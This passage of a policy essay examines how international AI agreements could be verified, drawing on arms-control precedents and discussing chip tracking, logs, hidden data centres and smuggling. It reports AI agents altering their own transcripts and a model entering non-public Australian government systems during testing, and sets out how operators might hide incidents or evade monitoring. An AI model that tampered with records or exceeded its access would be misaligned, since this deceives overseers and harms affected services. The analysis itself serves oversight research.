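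The treaty does not provide for inspections. Each state tells ICAO what it has done to comply, and ICAO passes this on to the others. A commission of 15 to 19 experts can propose technical changes, which take effect unless five or more states object within 90 days. The parties used this procedure to drop a fourth chemical in 2002 and to increase the minimum concentration of another by a factor of ten in 2005. Rules for AI logs would probably need a similar procedure, since chips change faster than explosives do.

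Governments had little to fear from the marker, because it wouldn't expose a government that had supplied a bomb. It helps airports catch terrorists, but it doesn't identify the factory that made the explosive, since manufacturers everywhere use the same few chemicals as markers.

### Recordings of missile tests

Missile telemetry is closer to the AI case, because it exposed the governments themselves. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel pressure to its engineers, and other countries can pick up the same signals. For example, dividing the engine's thrust by the acceleration that the missile's sensors record gives the missile's mass. A thrust of 2 million newtons and a reading of 20 metres per second squared give a mass of 100 tonnes at that moment.

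The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II arms treaty in June 1979. It allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile, and an existing missile counted as new if its weight changed by more than 5%. American analysts needed telemetry to check this, but the Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of it. As a compromise, the treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification.

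The negotiators didn't list the measurements that verification required. When Moscow later asked for a list, Washington refused because the list would have shown what American listening posts could pick up. In 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, mostly avoided the question of which measurements mattered by requiring each side, with limited exceptions, to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests without encrypting or jamming it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that each side also had to give the other tapes of the data. It had to describe the data format within 65 days of the test, and the receiving side could compare the tapes with its own intercepts.

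The United States and Russia supplied each other with machines to play the tapes, under the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*. A tape player can sit in a room by itself, so it is much less worrying than a rival's device on a data centre's cables.

New START, the 2010 successor treaty, did not limit the development of new missile types, so telemetry was less necessary. The treaty's verification system was also cheaper and simpler than START I's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The two sides kept a smaller telemetry exchange to promote openness. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, each year they would share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five, alongside 18 on-site inspections.

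Under the *New START Annex on Telemetry*, a side could not encrypt telemetry from the launches it meant to share, but could use any method to hide the rest. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that the parties had agreed to share only one launch a year and that Russia would probably pick a test of an ageing missile. If the Prover rather than the Verifier chose which AI logs to share, it could likewise pick runs that reveal little.

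Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States stopped providing telemetry that June, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had exchanged telemetry in some form for most of three decades, but the exchange depended on each side getting something in return.

### How the AI proposals compare

These arrangements seem to have been acceptable because both sides had the same duties, the cost was low, few secrets were at risk, and governments feared a common danger. The marker met all four conditions. Exchanging telemetry put more secrets at risk, which is probably one reason the exchange shrank once verification no longer depended on it.

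The AI mechanisms vary widely on the first three:

| Mechanism | Same duty on both sides? | Main cost | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Not as Washington now plans them | Low | Roughly where the chips are |
| Weight snapshots | Possible | New firmware, inspectors and a trusted cluster | Hashes, and whether the training records match them |
| Recording gateway on the network | Possible | Equipment, storage, guards and auditing clusters | Hashes, and the result of each audit |
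| Power meter for a whole building | Possible | Low | How much power the site uses, and when |
| Incident hotline | Yes | Almost nothing | Whatever the sender chooses to report |

A large state that believes AI will decide the balance of power could easily afford the monitoring equipment. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so equipment that met Cankaya's cost targets would cost less than $300 million, and ideally under $30 million.

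The lack of a comparable common danger is a bigger problem. Lockerbie had killed 270 people before governments negotiated the marker, while the AI incidents of 2026 hurt nobody. Baker and colleagues argue that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near-miss crisis could change the politics quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. That is plausible, but a mechanism adopted after a disaster can't record that disaster. It may also miss the next few, because new on-chip mechanisms would take years to reach wide use.

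### The advocates' case

Advocates of verification argue that it could make agreements possible between governments that don't trust each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each fears being the only one to hold back, so both race. If each can check the other, that fear is much weaker. The paper cites a precedent from late in the Cold War, when new methods of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

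To address concerns about secrecy, Harack and colleagues mainly propose that each side install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in its data centres, and that both examine a shared data centre that checks sensitive records without revealing them. The design allows for some unfavourable conditions, such as AI training spread across many small sites and intelligence agencies using AI for secret work. They still expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

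Baker and colleagues offer governments more choice. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- taps on the network
- sensors that measure power use or other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Once fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself. A government that refused logging firmware in its chips might still accept power meters and interviews. The first three layers need a lot more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie.

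In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, whereas reliable remote location checks probably need chips with better security. But an early agreement would be the most intrusive kind, because a state would have to admit foreign inspectors until devices could replace them.

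Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume that leaders have the political will to cooperate. That assumption is reasonable for studying whether verification could work, but it leaves open whether states would agree to it. Harack and colleagues discuss the politics in more depth and call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

### Objections, with the replies to them

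A government may object on grounds of sovereignty that foreigners should have no say over the computers on its territory. But states have accepted foreign inspectors for arms control. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, where they could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did a similar job in Utah.

The precedent is helpful but limited, because a missile factory makes weapons for one customer, while a large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and millions of individuals. A device that can only record would raise far fewer objections than one that can switch chips off. Baker and colleagues recommend that any mechanism with enforcement powers should need approval from several parties before it acts.

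States may fear espionage, because a monitoring device in a rival's data centre would be a good place to hide a listening device. Designers reply that the equipment can be simple enough for both sides to inspect and can send out only hashes, which the Prover checks before it sends them. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't learn about anything else.

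These precautions would protect models and customer data better than they would protect general information about a country's AI programme. Inspectors would still learn how many chips a site has and how busy they are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that even safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could reasonably conclude that inspections would give Washington more insight than talks would.

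If the log is built into the chip, every state that buys from Nvidia has to trust an American company and, indirectly, the American government. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. They propose developing open designs that anyone can examine, then scanning finished chips to check that they match. Reliably comparing a scan with a design is still an open research problem.

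Cankaya proposes that each side process copies of the data on its own machines instead of sharing chips. This would also suit the United States better. As China makes more of its own chips, American inspectors would face the same problem in reverse, because they would have to rely on logs from processors that a Chinese company designed. The United States already restricts Chinese telecoms equipment on security grounds and would be unlikely to trust such logs.

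States have usually kept their armed forces out of these arrangements or given them special terms, as they did with plastic explosives. Harack and colleagues think that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would be only very slightly verifiable today and still hard to verify after five years of work. They are more hopeful about military work in data centres, because their scheme is meant to be compatible with secrecy. I expect most governments to insist on an exemption anyway.

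Such an exemption would cover some of the accidents a rival would most want to know about. A limit on the number of exempt chips would at least stop a state from declaring all its data centres military.

**False alarms.** A wrong accusation between rivals can do damage, and an honest state may have to reveal more secrets to clear itself. If violations were rare, most alarms would be false even with a good test. For example, if 100 of 100,000 checks involved a real violation, a test that caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of honest work would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct.

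The best reply is to follow up with a different kind of check. If a second, independent test has the same error rates, about 90 of the violations and 10 of the honest cases would fail both. Nine out of ten remaining accusations would then be correct, but the two tests together would miss a few more violations. This is a good argument for Baker and colleagues' separate layers, provided that the layers are independent. A second sensor that reacts to the same harmless power fluctuation as the first would add little.

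### China's reaction to chip tracking

China has already objected to one kind of built-in signature. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to get into or control a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would require. It also cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

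Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer argued that such features would help hackers. Five days later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe and suggested it could be shut down remotely. That same week, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

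China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build up its own industry (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This makes it hard to tell how much of the complaint was about security.

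The low orders also weaken one possible bargain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax its broad export bans if it could verify how foreign customers use its chips. China might have accepted monitoring in exchange for better chips, but that offer appeals less to a government that wants to stop depending on American chips.

The complaint was about American control over chips in China without matching Chinese access to data centres in the United States. None of this amounts to a Chinese refusal of mutual verification, such as a network tap inspected by both sides and installed in both countries.

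### Would Washington accept the same terms?

The United States aims its chip tracking at other countries. Neither the White House's summary of its September 2026 agreement with China nor Bessent's public account of American aims includes an offer to let foreigners monitor data centres in the United States.

Such an offer has a precedent. In December 1967, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to international inspectors, except those with direct national security significance, although the treaty would not have required it. West Germany, Japan and others had worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the offer helped to address that concern. An agreement on those terms took effect in 1980.

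A similar offer for commercial AI data centres would make chip tracking look less one-sided. But developers would object to the risk to their trade secrets, and the US administration has shown little interest in international oversight. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

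### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have made some progress on telling each other about incidents. China announced a bilateral AI dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was published. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

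*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that negotiators also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither passage mentions verification. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

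Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

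A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. SALT II's rule on encryption had a similar gap.

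Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

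Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. He described no way to check this, and checking would be very hard. A perfect log from a data centre could show that a model recommended a strike, but not whether an officer considered the recommendation or approved it without thinking.

The United Nations has moved more slowly on verification. In 2024 a UN advisory body concluded that, if the risks of AI became more serious, states might need an institution with powers to monitor and verify, but it did not recommend creating one yet. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither has the power to inspect data centres or demand incident records.

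### Agreeing to reveal one's own accident

A state could accept monitoring in general and still reject a device that would expose its own accidents. Most of the verification proposals check compliance with a rule, such as a limit on training runs, so a government that intends to obey the rule can expect to pass. But a government that obeys every rule can still have an accident and be embarrassed when the device reveals it.

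Accidents may also be harder to verify than compliance with rules. Harack and colleagues say only "maybe" on whether five years of work would make the detection of computing emergencies verifiable.

A simple model shows when a government might agree anyway. Let q be the yearly chance of an accident at home and r the chance of one in the rival state. Let C be the cost of having one's own accident exposed and B the benefit of learning about the rival's. Ignoring everything else, the government gains from a mutual device if:

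r × B > q × C

If accidents are equally likely on both sides, the government should accept whenever B is greater than C. For example, if B is 3, C is 2 and each side has a 10% chance of an accident, the government expects to gain 0.3 and lose 0.2. If its own chance of an accident is 20% instead, it expects to lose 0.4 and should refuse. A country that runs many more experimental agents than its rival might therefore be more reluctant to accept, even if it is also more careful.

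After an accident, the government faces the full loss of 2 for an expected gain of 0.3, and would want to switch the device off. States would therefore have to agree before they know who will have the first serious accident, and withdrawal would have to be slow or conspicuous. The model leaves out the further benefit that the prospect of exposure might make developers more careful.

States have promised before to report their own accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose fallout may cross a border.

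Neither agreement put a rival's device inside anyone's reactor or missile silo. Governments also gave up fairly little by making the 1986 promise, because Chernobyl had just shown that other countries would detect a large release of fallout anyway. Many AI incidents have no natural signature, so a government that made a similar promise would have to reveal incidents it could otherwise keep secret. The US–China channel also carries only what the sender decides to report.

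Governments may be more willing to accept built-in signatures once an incident has reached another country. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence operation, and Washington would have needed a convincing way to show that it was an accident.

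A built-in signature could provide one. If the developer had deposited hashes of its test records before anyone complained, Chinese investigators could check that nobody had written the transcript afterwards as a cover story. They would still have to consider whether someone had staged the whole test. But the exposed state would want such evidence to exist, so governments would have a selfish reason to accept tamper-evident logs that stay sealed until another country reports a break-in. Those logs would not reveal an accident confined to the laboratory.

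## Whether the records would survive deliberate concealment

A government or company that wants to hide an incident, rather than use sealed logs to prove its innocence, could alter its records, do the work on hardware that keeps none, withhold the records, switch off logging, or dispute what the records show. How well a design withstands this depends partly on how much the Prover cares about looking honest. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. This helps the Verifier a great deal, because it needs to catch such an adversary only once. The assumption fails if the Prover no longer minds looking guilty, since it can then unplug the equipment.

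That assumption is less safe for accidents. A company that plans a forbidden training run can weigh the risks months ahead. After an accident, a few people may have to decide overnight whether to keep files that could end their careers, and getting caught tampering may seem the smaller danger. But few people prepare to hide an accident they don't expect, so the logs were probably still accurate when it happened.

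### Altering the record

Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and the check that it runs only approved firmware. Hardware security specialists generally agree. The owner of a data centre has that access. In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access was enough to defeat attestation on Intel and AMD server processors, and both companies replied that their products are not meant to prevent such attacks.

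Shavit therefore relies on inspecting the chips afterwards. Most attacks on hardware damage the chip, and he expects the damage to be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This is a judgement about the attacks known in 2023, and some attacks may not damage the chip.

Random inspection would be much better at detecting tampering across a large training run than tampering with the few chips involved in an incident. In the earlier example, a year-long run used 314 of a Prover's 100,000 chips. If tampering left a permanent mark on each of the 314, the 771 inspections in Shavit's plan for that year would have a 91% chance of finding at least one. If the owner had tampered only with the eight chips in one server, the chance would be about 6%. An incident investigator would therefore need the right to inspect a server of their choice. If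 the owner had replaced its chips by then, the serial numbers would no longer match the register.

Damage to the chip shows that somebody interfered with it, but doesn't restore the original record. Even an undamaged chip isn't conclusive if the Verifier suspects the chipmaker, which writes the firmware. Shavit notes that the problem gets harder if the chipmaker may be working with the Prover.

If the operator starts to tamper only after an accident, it may be too late to change part of the record without the Verifier detecting it. With a daily deposit of hashes, the operator has at most a day to rewrite an entry before a false version would fail to match the deposited hash, and with an hourly deposit it has at most an hour. In the version of Shavit's design where the chip waits for an outside server to confirm each hash, the operator has almost no time.

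AI systems, as well as people, may alter records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had made small changes to parts of roughly 7% of the July 2026 transcripts it evaluated. A record therefore has to be kept where the system it describes cannot reach it.

### Chips that dropped out of the records

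A Prover can avoid all this by using a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. The low-trust system of network taps is not meant to cover such sites. Its designers consider the problem very important but expect the solutions to be more political than technical.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing from official records. At his Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Nvidia had stopped selling to in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang said Megaspeed seemed not to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes, but he believed it had not diverted chips to China.

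According to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's staff had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. A simple count like this can reveal the gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where those chips went. Some may have been in transit or in storage.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One started from indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by how much each might sell. Both results are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

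| Estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From cases of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It is also more than six times the 100,000 H100s that a frontier developer might use for one training run. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

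Epoch AI's two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they draw on some of the same press reports. The known allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI estimates 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

A smuggled chip disappears from American records, but its new owner may run it openly in China rather than in a secret data centre, and Beijing could still declare it under a future agreement. Conversely, when a chip is rented out by remote access, the register gives its location correctly but doesn't show who is using it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, refers to reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore,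 Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit such rentals.

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how quickly this method stops working as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from above | How unusual it looks |
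|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

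A site at the limit could still do a lot of computing. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about a month, and 1,000 would pass it in ten months. Running the agents involved in an incident may take only a few servers, which would fit in a cupboard.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its demand stays high around the clock while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. Smaller data centres are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators would also have to distinguish a 0.1 MW site from millions of ordinary businesses.

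Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but obtaining electricity records normally requires the cooperation of the local power company, which a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to allow. Power data would therefore be more useful to a government looking for secret sites on its own territory, or to inspectors whose access is guaranteed by treaty.

Ownership records account for many more chips than satellite searches do, though less precisely. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI's researchers had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The data centres they had located and documented held only 15%, partly because they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips but to leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of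 a hidden cluster.

Trade statistics can show that something is missing without showing where it is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

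Individual documents are more specific but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade and company records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Chinese procurement records also showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. Records like these can identify a buyer, giving investigators a starting point.

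The best place to count chips is probably the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If inspectors registered every new chip at the factory and followed it to a declared site, they would have to search only for chips sold before registration began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today, because nobody could build a secret factory for such chips. They deliberately don't address whether governments would agree to it.

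All these limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites for finding such a site, since it would need builders, technicians and suppliers.

### When North Korea and Iran removed the cameras

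A Prover can also leave the recording equipment intact and refuse to hand over the records. In Shavit's design and in the gateway for network traffic, the Verifier holds hashes and the Prover keeps the originals. This protects the Prover's secrets, but the Verifier can prove that a record existed and still be unable to read it. A log sent to a regulator after a delay, or Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence readings, would already be outside the operator's control. But somebody else would then hold the operator's data, so a design can't fully protect the Prover's secrets and also guarantee that the Verifier will see the record.

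Nuclear inspectors have long faced this problem. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In late December 2002 North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras. The inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

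The seals and cameras worked, because the world knew within days that North Korea had ended the freeze. But no inspector saw what happened next to the roughly 8,000 used fuel rods in a cooling pond at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. When an American delegation visited in January 2004, the pond was empty. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2007 and expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. The hall was in a building that inspectors had been able to visit until the previous year. Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched places on Earth, and satellites could photograph the building's roof whenever the sky was clear.

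Iran took smaller steps. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of its cameras, although the cameras kept running. Iran stored the recordings itself and offered to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. The AI designs have a similar arrangement, in which the Prover keeps the originals, and Iran's offer shows how a government can bargain with such records. The IAEA had still not seen the recordings when Iran went further in June 2022.

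On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. By the next day Iran was removing 27 cameras, while about 40 others stayed in place. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would lose "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what a state has and what it has done with it. Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and putting the cameras back later could not recover the missing records.

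An AI operator that removed a network tap would be just as conspicuous, because the hashes would stop arriving. Its later activity would be harder to reconstruct than in the nuclear cases, because nuclear material retains some trace of how it was processed. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples from Yongbyon showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, although it had declared only one. If an AI operator deleted every copy of a transcript, inspectors would have nothing left to sample.

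However, an AI incident can be over much sooner than a weapons programme. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days. If an operator had switched off its recorders on the fourth day, it would have been too late to conceal the incident, provided that the hashes had already gone to someone else and the operator could not credibly claim to have lost the originals. Switching them off beforehand would conceal more, but the operator would have to expect the accident.

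Detecting a withdrawal doesn't guarantee a response either. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council didn't pass another resolution on the country until July 2006, after a round of missile tests. The other side may also stop sharing its own data, as the United States did with missile telemetry in 2023, so one government's decision could end the record in both countries.

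### How much a missing record proves

North Korea and Iran were open about what they had done. A covert adversary would be more likely to blame missing records on a broken disk. Honest operators also have missing records because of broken disks, power cuts, maintenance and privacy rules that require them to delete data.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator conceals something in 1% of months, and that its log has a gap in 60% of those months and in 2% of the months without concealment. Over 10,000 months, 60 of the 100 months with concealment would have a gap, as would 198 of the 9,900 months without it. Concealment would therefore account for 60 of the 258 gaps, or 23%.

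A gap therefore makes concealment 23 times as likely as before, but an innocent explanation is still more than three times as likely as concealment. That is a good reason to send an inspector, but not to accuse a government. These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Gaps from concealment in 10,000 months | Gaps from honest months | Chance that a gap means concealment |
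|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Honest gaps occur in 0.2% of months | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Concealment occurs in 10% of months | 600 | 180 | 77% |
| Two independent records both have a gap | 36 | 4 | 90% |

None of these figures comes from a real data centre. Nobody has published how often any of the proposed AI recorders leaves gaps when no one is concealing anything, so a Verifier could not yet do this calculation properly. A pilot would be valuable even if it only measured that rate.

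The second row suggests that the equipment's reliability matters as much as its security. Spare recorders and advance notice of maintenance would remove many of the innocent explanations. The third row is about context. If a victim has already traced a break-in to a company whose log is blank for exactly those days, the starting suspicion is well above 1%.

The last row holds only if the records are independent. A network tap and a power meter may not be, because one power cut could stop both from recording. A victim's server logs are better in this respect because the suspect can't switch them off.

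A complete log makes concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the original example, 40 of the 100 months with concealment have no gap, perhaps because the operator used hardware that the log doesn't cover. There are also 9,702 honest months with no gap. A complete log therefore lowers the chance of concealment from 1% to 0.4%, which is reassuring mainly because the chance was low to begin with.

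An agreement could avoid some of this uncertainty by making an unexplained gap a violation in itself, so that the Verifier would not have to prove what the gap concealed. But this would burden honest operators. At the 2% rate in the example, a country with 50 monitored sites would have about one innocent gap a month to explain.

### Disputing what the record shows

Even an intact record can be disputed. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the southern ocean like the one such an explosion produces. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many specialists in the US intelligence agencies disagreed. No government has admitted to a test, and no other evidence has settled the question.

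A government could claim that its AI logs were forged, though nobody claimed this about the satellite's data. A digital signature is meant to answer such a claim, but it works only as long as forging one is computationally infeasible. If someone found a feasible way to do it, an accused operator could dismiss a genuine log as a forgery, and a hostile Verifier could forge a log to incriminate an innocent operator.

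This became a practical concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing its unreleased models, each company had discovered that some of the encryption and related methods used online can be attacked. The flaws are mathematical, so no company can correct them as it would a programming mistake. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

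The statement leaves out the names of the affected algorithms, the researchers' methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. There are good reasons for secrecy while so many systems are still exposed, but outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the digital signatures of today's AI chips, or from what date a signature might be doubtful. The companies note that the weaknesses have always existed and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so someone else may have found them earlier.

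The companies say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards use different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, which include digital signatures. The advice to switch therefore suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods and that hashes are safe, but neither company has confirmed this.

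A record can still be verified after its digital signature becomes forgeable, as long as the hash function remains secure. Suppose an operator deposited the hash of a log in July 2026, and in 2028 somebody learned to forge the signature. A forged log would not match the deposited hash. The depositary has to be trustworthy, or the hash has to be so public that nobody could change it. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the New York Times, so every library that kept the paper had a copy. Depositing hashes protects old logs, but new logs still need a secure digital signature to show which chip wrote them.

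New cryptographic schemes can also prove weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. The attack affected no production system, and HAWK is not one of NIST's finished standards. Cryptographers hope to find such problems this early, before anyone depends on a scheme. A log that must stay convincing for ten years will still need a way to change its cryptography.

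That is easy for a file on a server and hard for a chip. In a press release of 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, warned that digital signatures on firmware and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update once an organisation has bought the device, and that replacing the hardware could be costly. Roots of trust are the built-in keys and checks on which a device's other security depends. A log written by the chip needs both the signatures and the roots of trust. If somebody could forge the chipmaker's signature, the chip might accept firmware that doesn't keep the log.

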